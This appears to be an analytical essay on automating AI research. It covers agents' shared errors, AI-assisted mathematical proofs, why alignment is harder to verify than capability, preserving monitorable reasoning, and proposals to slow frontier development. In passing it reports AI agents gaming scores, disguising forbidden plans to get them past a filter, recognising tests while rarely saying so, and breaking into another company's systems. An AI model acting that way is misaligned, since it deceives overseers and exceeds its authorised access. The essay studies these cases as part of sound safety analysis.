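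Human programmers make shared mistakes too. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 students who separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Each program was very reliable, but in a million tests they failed together far more often than they would have by chance. On some tests, eight programs failed at once.

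Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Voting among three programs still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Alignment research has a similar weakness, because a second model won't fix a flawed safety test if both models have to use it.

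There is less evidence about research ideas. Tang and Yang found that ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, still less than the 0.599 between human papers, which suggests that mixing models adds only limited variety. The choice of models also matters. When Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate judges in a small panel with less accurate but less redundant ones, the panel became more varied and slightly more accurate.

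**Human replication** could add more evidence than many further agent results. If the errors in 100 agent results have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the results provide as much evidence as 3.26 independent ones, and no number of further agent results would raise that above 3.33. A single human study of equal quality, with errors unrelated to the agents', would raise it to 4.26. The study would need its own method, because an exact repeat of the agents' experiment would also repeat its flaws.

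Agents can also vary their methods, sometimes without being told to. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on a question that 73 human teams had already studied, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code's analyses differed from one another about as much as the human teams' did, while Codex's were much more alike. The two agents' analyses still resembled each other more than either resembled the human work. This is evidence against agents always settling on one standard method, but it comes from a single social science question.

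The same experiment shows how people could draw a wrong conclusion from reasonable results. When the prompt asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. Most of those 18 runs had set no explicit rule for reaching a verdict. A laboratory could guard against this by deciding how to combine safety results before anyone has seen them.

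Deliberate variety brings a related risk, because whoever chooses the prompts can influence the conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets and gave the agents different attitudes to the hypothesis. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents strongly encouraged to find support than among agents told it was implausible. A laboratory that varies its prompts should therefore report every run.

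Assessors can also try to account for shared errors directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing a network of which results depend on which assumptions, a technique that some safety engineers already use. The network can include only the links people know about. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends appointing challengers to find flaws in the developer's reasoning, which might reveal some of the missing links. It also shows that to be 95% confident in a claim that needed seven parts to hold, the assessors had to be about 99.3% confident in each part. Shared errors matter less in this kind of argument, because one false part is enough to break it. They matter most when several results are supposed to support each other.

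Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and the score would depend on how well it did. This would save reviewers a lot of reading. But the score measures how well the new studies match the old conclusions, so a mistake shared by all the original papers could carry over without lowering the score.

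## Where AI systems do produce new ideas, and whether novelty can be requested

Both sides assume that automated researchers will stay conservative. Results from October and November 2026 give some reason to doubt this. In those months, AI systems proved three well-known conjectures, one of them with a great deal of help from a mathematician. How strongly these proofs challenge the assumption depends on who supplied the ideas and how new they were.

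### Three proofs

The most famous of the three is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Claude had substantial help from Alpöge. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with hundreds of results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account. He was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the real setting that resembled it. From there, he says, "Claude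 far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many points of a certain kind can exist by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero *m* times over at each of *N* points, then

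*N* ≤ *D* / *m*

With a degree of 1,000 and five repeats at each point, there can be at most 200 points. More repeats lower this limit, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude imitated one with a chain of theta lifts, established operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that a sum over the numbers up to *X* needed a chain of √*X* lifts, or 1,000 of them when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected the length of this chain to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

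Mathematicians can't yet say how new the whole argument is. After a very early look, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to symmetry, and on arithmetic geometry. Two days after the release, Gary Marcus had heard of no new techniques or concepts (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus, 2026), but two days is very little time to judge 17 million lines. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

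People seem to have contributed less to the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October and produced a Lean version the next day. The company contacted outside experts only afterwards. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. The equation is new, though mathematicians have long used auxiliary equations. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

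The third proof settled the long-open Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It shows that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't find the answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the start-up Physical Superintelligence built a research system around an unreleased Anthropic model, and that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the argument and understood it.

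### Old parts, unexpected results

Other results from October show more clearly what kind of novelty this is. One of OpenAI's models proved that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a verdict of "nothing much" on the proof's originality, because the paper presenting it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But it also quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had expected to see the result proved separately from the Riemann hypothesis. So a conservative method produced a result that surprised the experts.

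In another case, the model avoided the step where people had been stuck. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers among the fractions with the right kind of formula. The model proved that no algorithm exists for fractions either, and did so without defining the whole numbers.

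OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is even harder to reconcile with the idea that AI agents repeat what their field believes. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most specialists believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it. A system trained on that literature proved it false, and the proof was checked in Lean. Two of the three people who proposed the hypothesis are now helping to lead the effort to understand why it is false.

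Still, most of this is normal science in Kuhn's sense. Mathematicians had chosen the problems and already agreed on what would count as a solution. The AI systems were very inventive within those limits, but they didn't propose a new kind of mathematics or a different idea of proof, which would be closer to AI researchers abandoning gradient descent. The results do show that an agent with conventional habits can reach unconventional conclusions.

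### Choosing experiments well

Evidence from AI research is about a different skill, using experimental compute efficiently. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The researchers compared the model with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, so it needed about 43% as much to get equally far. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

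This counts against the complaint that AI agents have poor research judgement, but good judgement doesn't require a departure from the paradigm. Suppose that one of 16 recent changes has made a training run unstable. A researcher who undoes them one at a time will need about eight experiments on average, while one who undoes half of the remaining possible causes each time will need four. The second researcher has shown better judgement without having any unusual ideas about how to train a model.

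An agent that is very good at choosing experiments might even be more conservative, because it would see sooner that an odd proposal is doing badly. It could also give odd proposals a fairer trial, since each trial would take less compute. TasteVal can't distinguish these two possibilities. To do that, researchers would have to let agents choose between refining a working method and investigating a doubtful one with a larger possible gain, then record how the agents divide their compute.

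### What a checker makes affordable

In each of the mathematical results, a computer could check the final answer, so an idea could receive full credit if it worked, however strange it was. The mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates, 2026), a reference to a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to expert commentators. A computer can also check the result of a Go game, because the rules determine who won.

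Checking also makes a low success rate practical. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. They estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI paid between about $1,100 and $11,000 per result. The low success rate was workable because no mathematician had to search thousands of failed proofs for the good ones. Lean certificates covered only 42% of the results at release, so people still had many to check.

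Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree about much else in AI but agree on this condition. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Marcus expects less impact because formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult to get elsewhere. Both could be right if capability research is one of the fields where testing is easy enough.

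Even in mathematics, a computer check covers only the exact statement people give it. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow didn't match the written proof. Nobody has an agreed formal statement of "this AI system is aligned", as Lean's library already had for the Riemann hypothesis.

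### Research that is unsafe to verify

Capability research often has a usable way to check new ideas. If an agent proposes a new training method, a laboratory can train a model with it and measure the loss or a benchmark score. Alignment research often lacks such a check, and sometimes the only direct test would be dangerous.

Griffin, of the AI Security Institute, develops this point in a 2026 note, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Feedback can be direct, safe or in between. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does to a patient, while giving it to the patient is informative but may be fatal. To train an AI system to make money, developers could score it on a simulated trading account, then a real one, then the value of a whole company. The risk rises at each step, but even an irresponsible company could probably try the last one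 several times and learn from the results.

Even vague capability tasks can get this feedback. Nobody can score a document on company culture directly, but it may eventually affect profits. Similarly, the quality of a research idea eventually shows up in benchmark results. To get equivalent feedback on aligning a superintelligence, researchers would have to deploy it, see whether a catastrophe followed, and correct the training. Since nobody can do that, they have to rely on indirect measures, and Griffin warns that rewarding work for looking good to human evaluators may be unwise. This argument is only about whether the feedback is safe to get. A laboratory could get feedback on a new capability method without causing harm and still end up with a misaligned system.

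Griffin's argument depends on how well experience with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. If capabilities grow gradually, each generation gives a fairly safe test of methods meant for the next. One reader of the note found this encouraging, because model releases have become more frequent and the gaps between them smaller. The same reader pointed out that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. But this makes the comparison with capability research worse, because automation would then help least with the work that people already find hard.

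Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects automation to produce an asymmetric speedup. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the strongest models went from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. But properties such as honesty, or a willingness to accept correction, are hard even to define. Some parts of alignment, such as interpretability, do have benchmarks, according to Lermen, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 29% of test transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

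Automation can leave a laboratory worse off even if it speeds up research on both capabilities and control, because it may speed up capabilities research more. Suppose people would need three years to build a dangerous capability and three years to find a way to control it. If automation makes the capabilities research six times as fast and the control research twice as fast, the capability arrives after six months and the means of control after 18. The laboratory would then have the capability for a year before it could control it, whereas without automation both would have arrived at the same time.

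Lermen overstates one part of the contrast by arguing that a model can't fake high performance on capability tasks. The agents in Anthropic's April study found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. But capability scores are harder to fake for long, because customers will notice if a model can't do the work.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment, traces the difference between capability and alignment research to how results are ultimately judged. Laboratories can measure capabilities by revenue, or later by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but for alignment they can rely only on human judgement, which may be faulty. Failure is also less serious in capability research, since people can nearly always recover and try again. Dai concludes that capability research may be easier to automate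 as a matter of logic, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment would remove the difference. Carlsmith basically agreed that this was very possible.

### Which conservatism goes first?

Conservatism protects people mainly in capability research, where it keeps successor systems familiar. It does the most harm in the parts of alignment that need new concepts. If AI systems learn to pursue unusual ideas by training against good checkers, and capability research has better checkers, then conservatism could fade from capability research before it fades from those parts of alignment. This is an inference from separate pieces of evidence, and nobody seems to have measured conservatism in both kinds of research over time.

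Some evidence goes against the claim that a clear score leads AI systems to new ideas. Lean accepts any correct proof, however odd, and an open problem has no earlier proof to beat, whereas a new training method has to compete with one that people have improved for years. The Dublin agent had a clear score and still made mostly small changes, partly because its rule discarded any change that didn't help immediately. In ASI-Arch, the best designs contained fewer of the model's own ideas than the rest did. So a score that rewards only immediate improvement can make a system more conservative.

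Familiar methods had also failed for years on the mathematicians' problems, so the AI systems had good reason to try something else. In capability research, familiar methods still work. A laboratory that can lower its models' loss with better data has little reason to reward an agent for questioning gradient descent.

The cost of testing ideas also matters. If one bold idea in 200 works and each test costs $1,000, a laboratory will spend $200,000 on average for each success. If a fair test needs a $1 million training run, it will spend $200 million. Small-scale tests are much cheaper. But while a proof's validity doesn't depend on the size of the computer that found it, results from small experiments may not carry over to a production model, as the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed.

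On balance, the inference seems weak for a complete change of training recipe and stronger for modest changes of architecture, such as looping a transformer's layers. A laboratory can test looping fairly cheaply and see the gain in its scores, but it won't see the loss of readable reasoning unless someone measures it. A checker could therefore lead researchers to make the kind of small change that most damages monitoring, well before it leads anyone to replace pretraining.

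Checkers may also help alignment more than the inference implies. Where researchers can turn a question into a theorem or a benchmark, the methods that worked in October and November should be useful. Someone still has to show that the theorem or benchmark captures the question, and often people can only argue about whether it does.

### Setting novelty for each kind of work

If conservatism can be adjusted, a laboratory might be able to ask for more of it in capability research and less in alignment. The evidence suggests that a general request for originality does little. All five frameworks that Tang and Yang tested included a request for novel ideas, but most of the resulting ideas were still close to the starting papers.

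Changes to the workflow have done more. The Dublin agent altered code far more often once it had access to papers, freedom to edit and new instructions, though its successes didn't get any bigger. Alpöge's work with Claude suggests another method, in which a person who knows the field well enough to recognise a promising analogy asks the system to take that specific analogy as far as it can. That is a much narrower request than "be original". Alpöge had seen that one of OpenAI's October arguments was related to Stepanov's but simpler, and his timeline of the proof begins with that observation.

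A filter can force AI systems to propose new ideas, as Anthropic's novelty filter did on sycophancy and power seeking without lowering benchmark scores. For capability research, a laboratory could do the opposite and reject proposals that depart too far from the current design, though no one appears to have tried this. The laboratory could ask specific questions about each change, such as whether it removes broad pretraining or lets the model take more reasoning steps without writing anything down. Looping would fail the second test even though most researchers would call it a minor change. With questions like these, the laboratory wouldn't need a general measure of novelty, which embeddings provide badly.

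The filter would have to examine the code as well as the agent's description, since some agents in the August study disguised forbidden plans to get them approved. Sorting projects into capability and alignment would also be difficult, because better reinforcement learning on fuzzy tasks could help an AI system evaluate safety arguments and also make it more capable in general. An agent assigned to alignment might propose an architecture that is easier to interpret, and the laboratory would then have to decide whether that benefit justified an unfamiliar design. A cap on novelty set by department would miss such cases, so it would have to apply to any change that reaches the successor.

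In conceptual alignment research, the difficulty is judging novel ideas once they arrive. In the earlier example, where one proposal in 1,000 is good, reviewers who see 10,000 proposals accept 9 good ones and about 500 bad ones. Suppose that a request for novelty doubles the number of good ideas, but the bad ones are so unfamiliar that reviewers accept three times as many of them. Reviewers then accept 18 good proposals and about 1,500 bad ones, so the share that is good falls from about 1.8% to 1.2%. People also have three times as much to read, whereas in mathematics Lean could reject the 1,500 bad proposals overnight.

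## Choosing a safety strategy under both effects

A laboratory that can make its agents more or less conservative still has to decide which it wants. To compare the benefit with the harm, let *p* be the chance that successors stay within the current paradigm until they are powerful enough for misalignment to be catastrophic. Let *a* be the chance that people manage to align them if they stay within it, and *b* the chance if they don't. Then

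P(success) = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

People who see conservatism as protection are mostly thinking about *p*, and people who see it as an obstacle are mostly thinking about *a*. Nobody knows the real values of *p*, *a* and *b*, so the ones below are invented.

### What familiarity is worth

The table keeps *b* at 0.3 and changes one of the other numbers at a time.

| Change | Success before | Success after | Gain |
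|---|---|---|---|
| *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, with *a* at 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, with *a* at 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, with *p* at 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Raising *p* changes the chance of success by the size of the rise multiplied by *a* − *b*. Familiarity therefore helps most when known methods are nearly sufficient for familiar systems but would often fail on unfamiliar ones. Behavioural tests and action monitoring would mostly still work on a new design, so *b* may not be very low, and familiarity would then help less. If large neural networks are unusually hard to align, familiarity could even do harm. With *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.5, the same rise in *p* would lower the chance of success by 0.06.

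The gain of 0.21 is much larger than the gain of 0.02, but it assumes that somebody finds the ideas. A research programme with a one-in-ten chance of finding them would have an expected gain of about 0.02, the same as a guaranteed rise in *p*.

The formula also treats *p*, *a* and *b* as separate, although one disposition may affect all three. If the agents that keep successors familiar also supply fewer alignment ideas, even a small loss of ideas can cancel the benefit of familiarity. For example, if *p* rose from 0.7 to 0.9 while *a* fell from 0.8 to 0.7 and *b* from 0.3 to 0.2, the chance of success would stay at 0.65. If *a* instead fell from 0.4 to 0.3, with the same changes in *p* and *b*, the chance would drop from 0.37 to 0.29.

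The formula also omits time. Both *a* and *b* depend on how long people have to work on alignment before dangerous systems arrive, and conservative agents could shorten that time by speeding up ordinary capability research. The formula treats leaving the paradigm as yes-or-no, so looping a model's layers would leave *p* unchanged, even though it could lower *a* by removing readable reasoning.

### Protecting readable reasoning

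A laboratory could review every design change for its effect on readable reasoning and reject those that remove too much of it. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to take this effect into account. Hashim describes a stricter norm that some people favour, under which no company would ever give up monitorability for performance. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a legal case in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They begin with an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hashim, many people have argued that OpenAI could have stopped the agents much sooner if it had monitored their reasoning better.

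OpenAI has protected readable reasoning before. Pachocki writes that the company hid the reasoning of its early model o1-preview from users so that nobody would feel pressure to train the reasoning to look acceptable. Hiding it also helped OpenAI commercially, because it made the model harder for competitors to copy. Refusing to loop a model's layers would have no such benefit. Looping gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, so a company that refused alone could lose customers to one that didn't.

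The main objection is that reviewing designs can't stop most of the decline. Models are gaining control over their written reasoning and need less of it as pretraining improves. Pachocki adds that models increasingly mix this reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which puts indirect pressure on the reasoning.

None of these is a single architectural change that a reviewer could reject. But Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes contribute to the decline, so a review could still slow it and give developers time to find a replacement. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal activity.

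Reviewers also need to understand what they are reviewing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) lists this as the first of four minimum safeguards. By the time agents automate most of their research, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and why they believe the systems are safe. Clymer and colleagues set that threshold at the point where giving up agents would reduce a laboratory's productivity more than losing half its engineers and researchers would. They also say developers shouldn't let AI systems assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust those systems. All this takes more staff time as agents propose more changes.

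### People for the questions agents can't settle

AI agents already do well at alignment experiments that have a score. A laboratory could leave most of these experiments to agents and have its researchers work on questions that can only be addressed by argument, much as Cotton-Barratt recommends. A researcher who now spends a tenth of the week on such questions could in principle spend ten times as long on them.

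Two of Carlsmith's observations support this. First, alignment is a young field with few good examples to train AI systems on and few experts to give them feedback, so people's conceptual work now could also help train later agents. Second, people usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. It matters most when nobody can check the result by experiment.

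New concepts may also be useful whichever way AI develops. For example, a better way to decide what an alignment test should measure might apply to any kind of system. If it raised both *a* and *b* by 0.1, it would add 0.1 to the chance of success whatever the value of *p*. Few other kinds of work would remain as useful if the paradigm changed. An idea about how language models learn from human text, however, would raise only *a*.

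The obvious limit is the number of human researchers. Carlsmith calls it a recipe for disaster if capability research speeds up enormously while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans, unless safety needs little of their work. He also considers enhancing human researchers, for example by emulating whole brains on computers, but worries that this would take longer than the world is willing to wait.

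Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Wentworth, for example, became suspicious of the neurotransmitter measurements by thinking about what each experiment had actually measured. A laboratory could reduce this risk by having its conceptual researchers run some experiments. It would also have to prevent the time saved by agents from going into capability research, which Chan and colleagues think could easily happen.

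### Alignment agents that look further afield

Pachocki wants automated research to focus on new insights, algorithms and theories for alignment and monitoring. In his view, the central problem is generalisation, or how a model will act in situations unlike its training. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of this, and he thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, *a* may not rise much unless agents contribute their own ideas.

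Laboratories can influence what their agents become good at. Pachocki says OpenAI could improve its models' mathematics research with more effort, but that it prioritizes automated AI research and alignment because they seem more urgent. A laboratory could also apply a novelty filter to alignment proposals, as Anthropic did on two of its ten alignment failures.

This would use computing power on failed ideas and take a great deal of reviewers' time, since unfamiliar research is harder to check. Another objection is that, in the history Pachocki describes, progress on alignment has generally gone together with progress in AI as a whole. Training on human feedback, an alignment technique, made the first AI assistants possible, and chain-of-thought monitoring depended on the arrival of reasoning models. An agent that searches widely for alignment ideas may therefore find new ways to build more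 capable systems, and a laboratory under competitive pressure might use them.

In the formula, such an agent would raise *a* but lower *p*. Suppose *p* falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If known methods are weak and the new ideas raise *a* from 0.4 to 0.5, the chance of success rises from 0.37 to 0.42. If known methods are strong and *a* rises only from 0.8 to 0.85, the chance falls from 0.65 to 0.63. With these numbers, the search is worthwhile on average if the probability that known methods are weak is above about 29%. A laboratory that kept the resulting capability ideas out of its successors could justify the search at a lower probability.

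### Buying time

Slower capability research would help people whether they needed more ideas or just more testing. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Pachocki, Kaplan, Clark, Leike and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They want the option of slowing down, but the letter doesn't commit their companies to doing so. They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

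Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation and describes measures Anthropic is already taking. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

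Among other measures, Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

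Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead by delaying a training run for six weeks, but the delay probably postpones dangerous systems by much less than that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small largely because other research continues while the training run waits.

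The other measure is a waiting period. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen the period. The aim is to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

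Two analyses estimate how much a waiting period would delay various milestones if companies kept to it throughout the rapid progress. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others from Lifland.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
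| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Gould and Bostock explain that the waits achieve so little because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level. Even if all capability research stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add up to only 84 days.

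To see how much these delays might help, suppose that *a* is 0.4, so the chance of failure is 0.63, and that each extra year of alignment work reduces this chance by a fifth.

- Two or three days would add about 0.001 to the chance of success.
- Thirty-seven days would add about 0.014.
- A delay of 126 days would add about 0.05.
- A full year would add about 0.13.

If *a* were 0.8 instead, a year would add only 0.07. The case for a long slowdown is therefore strongest for people who think known methods are far from adequate.

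This helps explain why Amodei and his critics disagree. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises this as a belief in operational excellence with moderate caution. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI help. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks people need years, which is much longer than the US lead over China.

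The main objection to slowing down alone is that someone less careful might take the lead. RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, gives the example of a careful company that has an 80% chance of a good outcome if it moves quickly, while its rivals have 60%. If the careful company stops and the others carry on, the chance falls from 80% to 60%. The argument depends on the company being right that it is more careful than its rivals, and every company has reason to think this of itself. The argument also does not apply if all the companies slow down together, though an agreement to do so has its own risks. Shengjia Zhao of Meta, who signed the July letter, commented that pacing must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

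### Acting without knowing *a*

Protecting readable reasoning makes sense whether known methods are nearly enough or far from it. If they are nearly enough, readable reasoning is part of what makes them work. If they aren't, people will need it to check the agents searching for new ones, as Anthropic did when its monitor caught agents cheating. Conceptual work by people also makes sense either way, because it takes relatively little computing power and could help with unfamiliar systems too.

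A coordinated slowdown would also help in both cases, but how long a slowdown is justified depends heavily on *a*. A few months might be enough for someone who thinks known methods mainly need more testing. Someone who thinks alignment needs a new theory would want years, and the measures announced so far fall far short of that. A company that slows down alone is also betting that its rivals will follow or that they would handle the lead safely.

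A laboratory that keeps its capability agents conservative is assuming that *a* is well above *b*. It might reject better designs for a gain of only 0.02, or for no gain if the same restrictions made alignment agents less inventive. Pushing alignment agents towards novelty makes sense if known methods are inadequate and reviewers can recognise better ones. A laboratory could do both by applying different rules to different projects, provided it also checked every change that reached the successor.

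Measurement could better inform these bets. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether automation is speeding up safety research as much as capability research, and suggest evaluations and staff surveys as the easiest ways to start. They also want companies to record how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions. A laboratory could also count how many of its agents' proposals would replace part of the training recipe, and how many of those it adopted. A rising count would be an early warning that *p* was falling. There is no such count for *a*, but it would be some evidence that known methods were holding up if alignment methods tuned on one generation of models kept working on the next without major changes.
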